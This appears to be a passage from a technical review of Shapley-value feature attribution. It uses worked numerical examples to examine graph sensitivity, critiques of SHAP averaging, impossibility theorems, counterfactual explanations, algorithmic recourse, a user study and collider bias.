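Witter and colleagues also learned the graphs for their 156 datasets from the data. Where an algorithm left the direction of an arrow open, they picked one and treated the finished graph as correct. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how closely an estimator matches the exact scores for that graph, not errors in the graph, which they leave to future work. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to a wrong graph but don't measure how sensitive it is.

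The most detailed measurements come from Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), whose *Causal Integrated Gradients* presents a related method. It scores features using the model's slopes and the arrows of a causal graph, without the Shapley formula. They simulated cells in which certain genes control others and measured how well the scores identified the controlling genes. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8 out of 100. They then altered the arrows in the core of the network.

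| Share of arrows altered | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because their software estimates each arrow's strength from the data and gives false ones a strength close to zero. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) found a similar pattern for a method that traces faults to their root cause. The method scored 84% and 88% in two runs with the true graph, 84% with many false arrows added, and 76% with half of the arrows and hidden-cause links deleted.

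Users take a risk if they add an arrow whenever they are in doubt, because a false arrow gets a strength near zero only if the rest of the graph already explains why the two features are related. For example, if x1 and x2 always match because of a hidden common cause, and the user draws an arrow from x1 to x2 instead, the software will estimate a very strong effect.

Leaving an arrow's direction open seems safer than guessing it. *Use What You Know* (2026) tested this with neural networks that estimate causal effects from data and a partial graph. Giving the networks wrong directions made their estimates much worse very quickly, while hiding the same arrows made them worse only gradually.

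Some sensitivity to the graph is desirable, since a real change in the causal structure should change the scores. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) makes this point about scores that depend on the order of the features. But a single list of scores doesn't show how much they depend on a doubtful arrow, and averaging over the possible graphs doesn't solve this. In the example with three graphs, x1 scores 1 in one graph and 0 in the other two, so the average of 0.33 is wrong for all three.

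*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the smallest and largest effect over all the graphs that fit what the user knows. The paper does this for ordinary causal effects, but the same idea works for the three-graph example, where x1 would score between 0 and 1, x2 between 0 and 2.5, and x3 between 3 and 6. The user would know that x3 has the largest score under every graph, but not whether changing x1 or x2 would affect the prediction.

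## Does an average over all combinations of features answer a causal question?

If the features are independent and none affects another, most of the problems described so far disappear. The marginal, conditional and causal rules agree, every filled-in input can occur, and nobody has to choose between causal graphs. The amount a feature adds when it joins a coalition is then a real effect on the program's average output. But a Shapley value averages many such effects, and some critics argue that this average doesn't answer the questions people ask about a prediction.

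### Equal shares of a product

Kumar and colleagues begin with linear models, where averaging loses nothing because an independent feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Suppose instead that a program multiplies d independent inputs, each averaging zero. If any input is missing, the average output is zero, so the feature that joins last receives the whole output as its contribution. Each feature is last in 1/d of the orders, so it scores f(x)/d whatever its own value.

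For x = (10, 0.1, 1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/3. The effects of changing the inputs can be far from equal:

| Feature | Value | Score | Output if the value rises by 1 | Output if the value becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 1/3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 11 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |

The equal scores fit the last column, since resetting any one input to its average makes the output zero. But they would mislead someone deciding which input to increase. The tie also depends on the averages being zero. If each input averaged 1, the scores would be 4.95, −4.95 and 0.

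Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in its list. Without it, other scoring rules become possible, such as one that gives zero to features that add nothing and divides the total equally among the rest. For the model 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 1), with averages of zero, that rule gives 2 and 2 instead of the Shapley values of 3 and 1, which hides the difference between the coefficients. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative when a model multiplies its features.

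However, symmetry and efficiency force the three scores of 1/3 even without linearity, because the features have identical roles in the value function. Linearity extends this equal division to every other model, because any value function is a sum of simple ones, each of which equals a fixed amount when all the features in a given set are present and zero otherwise. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) instead questions efficiency, because requiring the scores to add up to the total may be undesirable when features interact.

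### "Why P rather than Q?"

Kumar and colleagues also object that people don't explain things this way. They rely on a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that didn't happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?" A full set of Shapley values loosely fits this form, with the average prediction as Q. But the average may be a prediction the model never makes, such as 0.5 for a program that returns only 0 or 1.

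Each step in the calculation is also a contrast between a coalition with the feature and the same coalition without it. With 20 features, a single score averages 524,288 of these contrasts. People select the few contrasts that matter to them, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging every contrast gives a sensible summary.

Their example, from Miller's review, is a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the explanation, because no beetle grows long wings without it, whereas either mutation can replace the other. We can compute Shapley values using as the reference a beetle with neither mutation, kept at a temperature that doesn't produce long wings. For a long-winged beetle with both mutations, temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation scores 1/6, so the ranking agrees with people's preference.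 For a long-winged beetle with only one mutation, temperature and that mutation score 1/2 each.

That tie conflicts with the preference Miller describes, but it is a reasonable causal claim because this beetle needed both the temperature and its one mutation. So the research on contrasts is better evidence about which explanations people find natural than about whether the scores are causal.

### Measuring what the average hides

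In 2021, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, proposed a way to measure how much information the average loses. They compare two programs whose inputs are independent and average zero:

f1 = x1 + x2 + x3

f2 = x1 + 2·x2·x3

At (1, 1, 1), f1 and f2 both return 3, and every feature scores 1 in both. But raising x2 by 1 increases the output of f1 by 1 and that of f2 by 2. In f2, x2 adds nothing if it joins the combination before x3 and 2 if it joins afterwards, and its score is only the average of the two.

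To calculate the residual of x2, list every step at which a feature joins a coalition. Write down what x2 adds at its own steps and zero at all the others. Then find the value function whose steps come closest to this list, by least squares. The residual is the difference between the list and the fit. For f2, leaving out x1 because it doesn't interact with the others, this gives:

| Step | Added by x2 | Closest fit | Residual |
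|---|---|---|---|
| x2 joins first | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x3 joins second | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x3 joins first | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 joins second | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The fitted steps add up to 1, the Shapley value of x2, in either order. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) proves that the fitted steps always add up to the Shapley value. The residual is zero at every step only if x2 adds the same amount to every coalition. The residuals of x3 have the opposite signs, so they cancel those of x2, which shows that x2 and x3 interact only with each other.

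A large residual can show that a small score is misleading. In an invented example, a program admits men only to one department and women only to the other. For a rejected woman, gender and department both score zero, but their residuals aren't zero. Kumar and colleagues also trained a decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, the light level raised the average prediction from 0.24 to 0.40 when it was added first, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 when it was added after the hour. Its score, the average of these two changes, was only about −0.04.

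A residual shows that a score leaves out information, but users can't tell from it what a particular change would do. Under the conditional rule, correlated features also produce residuals, even in a linear model. The calculation covers every coalition, so it is limited to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether residuals would help people make better decisions.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest score

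In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva base another critique on a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding them at their actual values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

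*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives the example of a program that takes four independent yes/no features, each of which is 1 half the time. The program returns 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and 0 otherwise.

At (1, 1, 1, 1), the program returns 0 because x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. Holding those three at 1 guarantees the output, and no other minimal set of features does, so x4 is irrelevant. The table shows how much fixing x4 changes the average output, depending on how many of the other features are already held fixed.

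| Other features in the coalition | Average output without x4 | Average output with x4 | Added by x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all orderings of the features, x4 is added after zero, one, two or three of the others equally often, so its score is the average of the last column, about 0.172. The four scores must add up to −3/16, which leaves about −0.120 for each of the other three. So x4, the only irrelevant feature, has the largest score in absolute value.

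Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked the Shapley values for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all. They conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score whenever there are four or more features. These results show that mismatches between score and relevance aren't rare among the functions checked, but they don't show how often mismatches occur in trained models, since few of those resemble a function picked at random.

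A defender of Shapley values can reply that relevance differs from average contribution. The program uses x4, and when nothing is known about the other features, x4 = 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score reflects effects like this one. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves point out that once a coalition is sufficient, adding another feature changes nothing, so only insufficient coalitions contribute to a Shapley value, whereas relevance depends on which coalitions are sufficient. *Null importance* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a feature adds to a model's accuracy when all the others are available from what it adds on average over all subsets.

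This reply justifies the formula, but it doesn't justify the common reading of 0.172 as the effect of x4 on this decision. If x4 were 0, the output would still be 0, and no change to the other features could make it 1. With x4 left as it is, changing any one of the three features with lower scores would make the program return 1.

### Corrected scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its corrected value function v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example above, only coalitions that contain x1, x2 and x3 have a value of 1, so those three features score 1/3 each and x4 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

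When the output is a number, the user has to decide how large a change counts as a different output. One of their small regression trees returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 1.5 if x2 = 1 and −0.5 if x2 = 0. At (1, 1), the ordinary scores are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, although x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output. If the user ignores changes of up to 0.4, the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. With a tolerance of 0.6, fixing x2 at 1 is also enough to keep the output within the tolerance, so each feature scores 1/2.

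The corrected scores are also harder to compute, and for some types of model they are NP-hard while ordinary scores take polynomial time. An easier method is to run SHAP on a function that returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, and the easier method never did. But it doesn't fix the four-feature example, where the new function is 1 minus the old one, so every score changes sign and x4 still has the largest score in absolute value.

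### Necessary and sufficient causes

Other methods report answers to what-if questions instead of shares of a prediction. Two of these answers come from Judea Pearl:

- The probability of necessity is the chance, among cases that have both a feature and an outcome, that the outcome would not have occurred without the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance, among cases that have neither, that adding the feature would have produced the outcome.

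For the beetles, suppose that the right temperature and each mutation occur independently, half the time each.

| Cause | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Right temperature | 1 | 3/4 |
| First mutation | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The temperature is always necessary for long wings. Removing the first mutation from a long-winged beetle that has it affects wing length only if the beetle lacks the second mutation, which is true half the time. These proportions don't have to add up to a meaningful total, and here they don't.

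LEWIS, a system by Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, uses a causal graph to estimate probabilities of this kind for a program's decisions. When the question is about changing people and not just a program's inputs, the analyst also needs assumptions about what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances, which can't be derived from records alone.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that Watson and colleagues showed that a feature's Shapley value measures its sufficiency across subsets of features. The paper itself treats a set of features and all the remaining features as two players in a game. It finds that searching for a set that is both sufficient and necessary is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on that set's Shapley value.

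### Scoring sets of features

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score whole sets of features and don't require the scores to add up. For a coalition C and an observed outcome y, the score is

E(C) = 1 − log P(Y = y | do(C)) / log P(Y = y)

The score is 1 if setting the features in C to their actual values guarantees the outcome, 0 if it leaves the outcome's probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the outcome less likely.

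In their example, a computer system goes down only if two components both fail. The components fail independently, the first 10% of the time and the second 80%. The table compares ICECREAM's scores with Shapley values for whether the system is down.

| What happened | ICECREAM, first | ICECREAM, second | ICECREAM, both | Shapley, first | Shapley, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both failed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
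| Neither failed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

When neither component fails, each is sufficient on its own to keep the system running. ICECREAM therefore gives each component a full score, while the Shapley formula divides a total of −0.08 between them. But a full score shows only that a component was sufficient, not that the system needed it, because if the first had failed, the second would still have kept the system running.

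To explain a prediction, ICECREAM tries coalitions in order of size and returns the smallest ones whose scores reach a chosen threshold. Oesterle and colleagues tested it in 2023 on a random forest that used 21 features to rate credit applications. For one applicant rated high-risk, it returned age group, housing and job status, while SHAP's top three features were credit purpose, housing and personal status. The researchers could randomize all 18 features outside ICECREAM's set without changing the rating, but only 16 when they followed SHAP's ranking. On average, the two methods did about equally well across the applications for which ICECREAM found a small set. ICECREAM's advantage is that it also identifies how many features are enough, which a ranking doesn't.

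ICECREAM did better in a simulated network of ten cloud services, where the task was to find the errors behind a failure. When more than two errors combined to cause the failure, ICECREAM remained close to 100% accurate, while the other methods became much less accurate. The researchers gave it the correct causal graph. ICECREAM doesn't yet work for continuous outcomes, and the search becomes slow if no small set is sufficient.

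Interaction values still have to add up, but some of the credit goes to groups of features. Kumar and colleagues describe one version, the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores every group up to a size the user picks. For f2 = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with pairs allowed, x1 gets 1, the pair x2 and x3 gets 2, and everything else gets zero. Scoring only single features gives each one a 1, which hides the interaction between x2 and x3.

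The result depends on the maximum group size the user allows. For the product of three inputs at (10, 0.1, 1), allowing only pairs gives each pair 1/3, so the output is again split equally. Allowing groups of three gives the whole output to the trio, which correctly shows that the inputs matter only in combination. It still doesn't show that raising x2 by 1 would change the output a hundred times as much as raising x1 by 1.

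## Do the scores help people decide what to do?

Someone whose loan application fails usually wants to know what to change. A Shapley value can be a poor guide to this even when the model has a single feature and there are no combinations to average over. Kumar and colleagues give this example:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Across the population, x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the average output 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x scores +2. That is the highest output the model can give, and any change in x lowers it. Someone who saw only that x was above average and had a positive score might wrongly conclude that raising x further would help.

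The score correctly compares this person with the average, but the person needs a different comparison. Merrick and Taly's method lets an analyst use a desirable case as the reference instead. With one feature, the score then equals the difference between the outputs for the two cases, which is the effect of moving from one case to the other. With several features, the score again averages this effect with many others.

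### Three models with the same score

A feature x can have a score of +2 no matter how the model's output responds to a small change in x. The three models below all have an average output of 0 and an output of 2 at x = 1.

| Model | Output at x = 0.9 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | +2 |
| 2 − (x − 1)² | 1.99 | 2 | 1.99 | +2 |
| 4x − 2x³ | 2.14 | 2 | 1.74 | +2 |

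Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether to raise x, lower it or leave it alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the problem is general. They make three assumptions:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction (the efficiency axiom).
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
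- A rich enough class of models: the user knows only that the model belongs to some class, and the class includes models that can bend in one place without changing elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and answers yes or no after looking at the scores. Sensitivity is the user's chance of a correct yes, and specificity is the chance of a correct no, each for the model in the class on which the user does worst. The theorem is that

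sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which already add up to 1. So no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The idea of the proof is to build pairs of models like those in the table:

1. Take a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. By linearity and completeness, a feature's score is its own function g at the person's value, minus the average of g.
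2. Bend g near the person's value so that it rises there, without changing g at that exact value.
3. If this shifts the average of g, change g somewhere far away to bring the average back.
4. Do the same again, but make g fall instead of rise.

The two models give the person the same scores, so the user must answer yes with the same probability, p, for both. The user is therefore right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p.

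The argument fails for linear models because each feature's slope is the same everywhere. A feature's marginal score is its slope times the difference between the person's value and the average, so anyone who knows that difference can work out the slope, unless the difference is zero.

The same limit applies to other tasks, including checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature and finding changes that would reverse a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. In the table, two extra runs, at 0.9 and 1.1, are enough to tell the three models apart. The number of runs grows quickly if several features may change together. Trying every combination of ten values per feature takes 1,000 runs for three features and 10 billion for ten. A person who can change only two or three things about their application doesn't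 need the larger search.

### How much the theorem rules out

Because the theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for every model somebody trains. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a result that helps to show when they are informative. They consider features that run from 0 to 1 and methods that are complete relative to a reference case x′, are linear, and give zero to unused features. They also assume that a small change in the model can't change the scores much. Then

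score of feature j ≈ (slope of f in feature j) · (x_j − x′_j)

and the error across all the scores is at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the model changes. If a model is nearly straight, its scores therefore do carry information about its slopes. In the quadratic example the slope at x = 1 is zero, so the whole score comes from the curvature.

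Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the axioms. They find completeness too restrictive when combined with the rule about unused features, because together they fix the scores of any one-feature model. They propose keeping only linearity. They first choose scores for simple models that return 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it, then add these up to score more complicated models. In their first example, which has two features, the score of x1 is the average output when x1 keeps its actual value and x2 ranges evenly over all its values.

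Dropping completeness in this way doesn't help the person at x = 1. For a model with one feature, the new score is the output, which is 2 for all three models in the table. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for scoring the components of language models, is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Only a separate test can show how well its scores predict a model's behaviour.

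Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical defence, that a method can mislead in some cases and still do more good than harm. It reports that different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. It also points out that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, plotting a feature's SHAP scores against its values across many cases reproduces the model's curve for that feature.

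Plotting the scores for several inputs would show the peak in the quadratic example, where the scores at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 1.99, 2 and 1.99. But the theorem is about the scores for one case, which are all that an applicant normally gets. In a one-feature model, each score is the model's output minus a constant, so plotting the scores amounts to running the model many times, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

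### Asking for the change itself

Software can search for a change that would reverse the decision, rather than score features. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what that change is. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have made an offer if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and his colleagues wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

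The software looks for the input closest to the person's own that gets a different decision:

minimize distance(x*, x) subject to decision(x*) ≠ decision(x)

In the quadratic example, if the person at x = 1 needs an output above 2, the search correctly finds no way to get one.

The result depends on how the analyst measures distance, and there may be several good answers. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people more than one, and considering which features those people can change. The method needs no causal graph because, by definition, "all other variables had remained constant". It therefore describes the model, as the marginal rule does. Wachter and colleagues note that such statements describe what a decision depends on and need not reflect how the world works.

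In later theoretical work, Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation is uninformative, in their technical sense, if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function. It becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how steeply the model's output can rise or fall. They suggest that developers could disclose such properties, or give explanations that hold for a whole region of inputs around the person's own. Without such measures, they find it hard to see how counterfactual explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

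Their standard is about learning how the model works in general, which an applicant may not care about. Knowing that £45,000 would have been enough is useful even if the applicant learns little about how the program handles other applications.

Similar people can also get very different advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can, in general, both point people towards a useful change and give similar scores to similar people. Their result covers SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

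For example, suppose a program accepts values of x below 0 or above 10. The shortest route to acceptance is to lower x for someone at 4.9 and to raise it for someone at 5.1. The scores must pass through zero if they change gradually between these two people, and at zero they give no direction. If the scores switch suddenly, two almost identical people get opposite advice. As one remedy, Fokkema and colleagues discuss returning several attributions, so that a person in the middle could see both directions.

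### When one change brings about another

Holding everything else constant is easy in a data file but often impossible in life. Suppose a lender's program computes

score = income + 2·savings

and approves applicants who score at least 80. The average applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 20. One applicant has an income of 40 but savings of only 10, so the program returns 60. For this applicant, each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings.

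| Change | Savings afterwards | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 |
| Income rises by 10, savings stay fixed | 10 | 70 |
| Income rises by 10, savings respond | 15 | 80 |
| Income rises by 20, savings stay fixed | 10 | 80 |
| Income rises by 20, savings respond | 20 | 100 |

Raising income by 10 adds 10 points to the score if savings stay fixed and 20 if savings rise too. For an applicant who needs 20 more points, a counterfactual explanation that changes only income would give 20 as the required raise, twice what the applicant needs if savings also rise.

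The marginal Shapley values are even less helpful. The applicant's income is exactly average, so its score is 0, while the score for savings is −20. The applicant might conclude that income isn't worth changing, although a modest raise would be enough for approval. Causal Shapley values are also 0 and −20 here. They use the causal graph, but only to measure what the applicant's present income contributes compared with the average, not what a different income would do.

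*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a similar example to argue that advice should be about actions. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the program requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000. If the balance stayed the same, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, $85,000 is enough, because the balance then rises to $28,000.

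Ignoring these knock-on effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, so each extra unit of income reduces savings by half a unit. In the first example, a raise of 10 would then add 10 points through income and remove 10 through savings, so no raise would get the loan. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher altitude. The move also lowers the temperature, which may cancel the benefit.

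Their alternative is to look for the cheapest set of interventions that reverses the decision once all the effects have spread. For the applicant with an income of 40, the calculation goes like this:

1. Write down how savings depend on income: savings = ½·income + u, where u stands for everything else about the person.
2. Use the applicant's records to find u. Since 10 = 20 + u, u is −10.
3. Set income to a new value, such as 50, and keep u the same.
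4. Recalculate savings as 25 − 10 = 15, and run the program on the new values.

They prove that copying the changes in a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. The applicant could also keep the other features from changing, but that may be difficult or impossible.

The calculation requires much more knowledge than a counterfactual explanation does. It needs the equation linking the features as well as the direction of the arrow, and it assumes that no hidden causes link them. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach for people who know less. In the lending example, if half of such applicants save half of any extra income and the others save none, a raise of 10 succeeds with probability 1/2 and a raise of 20 always succeeds, so a cautious adviser would recommend the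 larger raise.

All these methods aim to change the program's decision, which isn't always what matters. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the real outcome may stay the same even if the decision changes, as it would for the diabetes patient whose glucose reading falls. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) recommends only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome.

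### What users make of the scores

Most people who look at SHAP scores are developers or analysts judging a model or a case. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 critique collected early evidence that such users overestimate what they learn from the scores. In a study published that year, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

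Two older studies had similar results. Passi and Jackson spent time with a corporate data science team and in 2018 described a meeting where managers judged a model useful based only on its list of important features. Some of the features matched their intuitions, and a data scientist explained the surprising ones by saying that models use complex mathematics. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helped people judge if a prediction was correct and found no evidence that it did.

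The most detailed recent test is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 study by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto. It compared eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Of the 37 participants, five were professional fraud analysts and 25 had used Shapley explanations before. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud.

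For each case, participants saw the features, the model's risk score, and usually a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. The control condition had no explanation. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers assigned the conditions at random and adjusted the results for case difficulty and the participant's experience.

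The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, a value of 1 means no difference from the average explanation.

| Values used for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Even draws from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
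| Marginal rule | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal rule, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| A similar case with a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Confidence rose most under the conditional rule, where the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% above those without an explanation. The median review took between 0% and 16% longer with an explanation.

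The study treats this combination as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. That risk seems real, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The ratio of 1.19, for example, has a standard error of 0.23, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. Higher confidence also doesn't prove that explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, but that could be partly because those cases were harder for everyone.

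The participants judged cases rather than trying to change an outcome, so the study can't show whether the scores would help an applicant get a loan. It also left out causal Shapley values, because they need strong causal assumptions and take too long to compute for a system that has to respond in milliseconds.

The researchers also could not predict people's reactions from the standard automatic tests of explanations. One test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another rates explanations higher when they concentrate the credit on a few features, on the theory that these are easier to understand. In this study, participants were less confident when the credit was more concentrated, and the variant that concentrated it most was among those they found confusing.

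## Do the scores show what causes the outcome in the world?

Scientists often use SHAP to learn about a disease or a market rather than about the model. They train a model to predict an outcome, rank the features by their SHAP scores and look for causes among the highest-ranked. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a 2025 review of research on the genetics of brain disorders, describes finding new risk factors as one of the usual reasons for using SHAP.

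The scores can describe a model correctly without showing what causes the outcome, because a model can use any feature that helps it predict. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) give the example of a teacher who estimates from grades how long each student studied. Grades predict study time well, so they would get a high SHAP or LIME score, but adding points to a student's grade wouldn't change how long that student had studied. Zhao and Hastie also describe a 2015 model of pneumonia deaths in which patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a doctor had concluded that asthma was protective and sent these patients home, some of them could have died.

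### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Grades and asthma are at least associated with the outcome. A feature can also get a large score when it has no association with the outcome at all, as in the example of the patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. Martin and Haufe give numbers for it in *cc-Shapley*:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

G is the glucose reading. C is the amount of carbohydrate at breakfast, which has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. C and Y are independent, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

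Suppose the reading is 125. After a small breakfast (C = 30), the expected reading is 97 without diabetes and 137 with it, so 125 suggests diabetes. After a large one (C = 90), the expected readings are 121 and 161, so 125 suggests a healthy patient. The exact probability is

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.73)))

The table gives the scores for a model that returns this probability. The last two columns show Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley.

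| Breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Conditional score of breakfast | Conditional score of glucose | cc-Shapley, breakfast | cc-Shapley, glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 30 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| C = 90 | 0.0003 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

Breakfast size alone doesn't help predict diabetes, so it contributes nothing when it is added first. Given glucose alone, the probability of diabetes is 0.07. Adding breakfast second raises that probability to 0.81 if the breakfast was small and lowers it to nearly zero if it was large. Breakfast's conditional score averages the two orders, so it is half of the second change, and a large breakfast looks protective. Marginal scores have the same pattern, because the probability falls as breakfast size rises with glucose held fixed.

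Both rules describe the model accurately, and the model correctly subtracts the part of the glucose reading that breakfast explains, as a good diagnostician would. But it would be wrong to conclude from the scores that eating more carbohydrate prevents diabetes.

Glucose is a collider here, because arrows from breakfast and diabetes both point to it. Collider bias is the association that appears between two variables when an analysis holds fixed a collider between them, or something the collider affects. A suppressor is a feature that can improve predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Breakfast is a suppressor here, because it accounts for half the variation in glucose among people with the same diabetes status. Statisticians have defined suppressors in several conflicting ways, and Martin and Haufe use the term for any feature connected to the outcome by a path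 that contains a collider.

Scoring each feature on its own would avoid the problem by giving breakfast a score of zero. But it would also give zero to both features in the XOR example, where neither is informative without the other.

### Setting the other features

cc-Shapley keeps the combinations but treats the feature it is scoring differently from the rest. When feature j joins a coalition S, its contribution is

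E[Y | x_j, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

The analyst sets the features in S by intervention and only observes feature j, then averages the contributions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level removes the arrows into it, so glucose no longer connects breakfast with diabetes. Breakfast therefore scores zero in every combination. Glucose keeps its score, including the improvement from knowing about breakfast.

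Feature j has to be observed because setting the glucose level wouldn't change whether the patient has diabetes. Do-Shapley values are therefore zero for both features, because they set every feature. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output instead of the disease, and they again make a large breakfast look protective.

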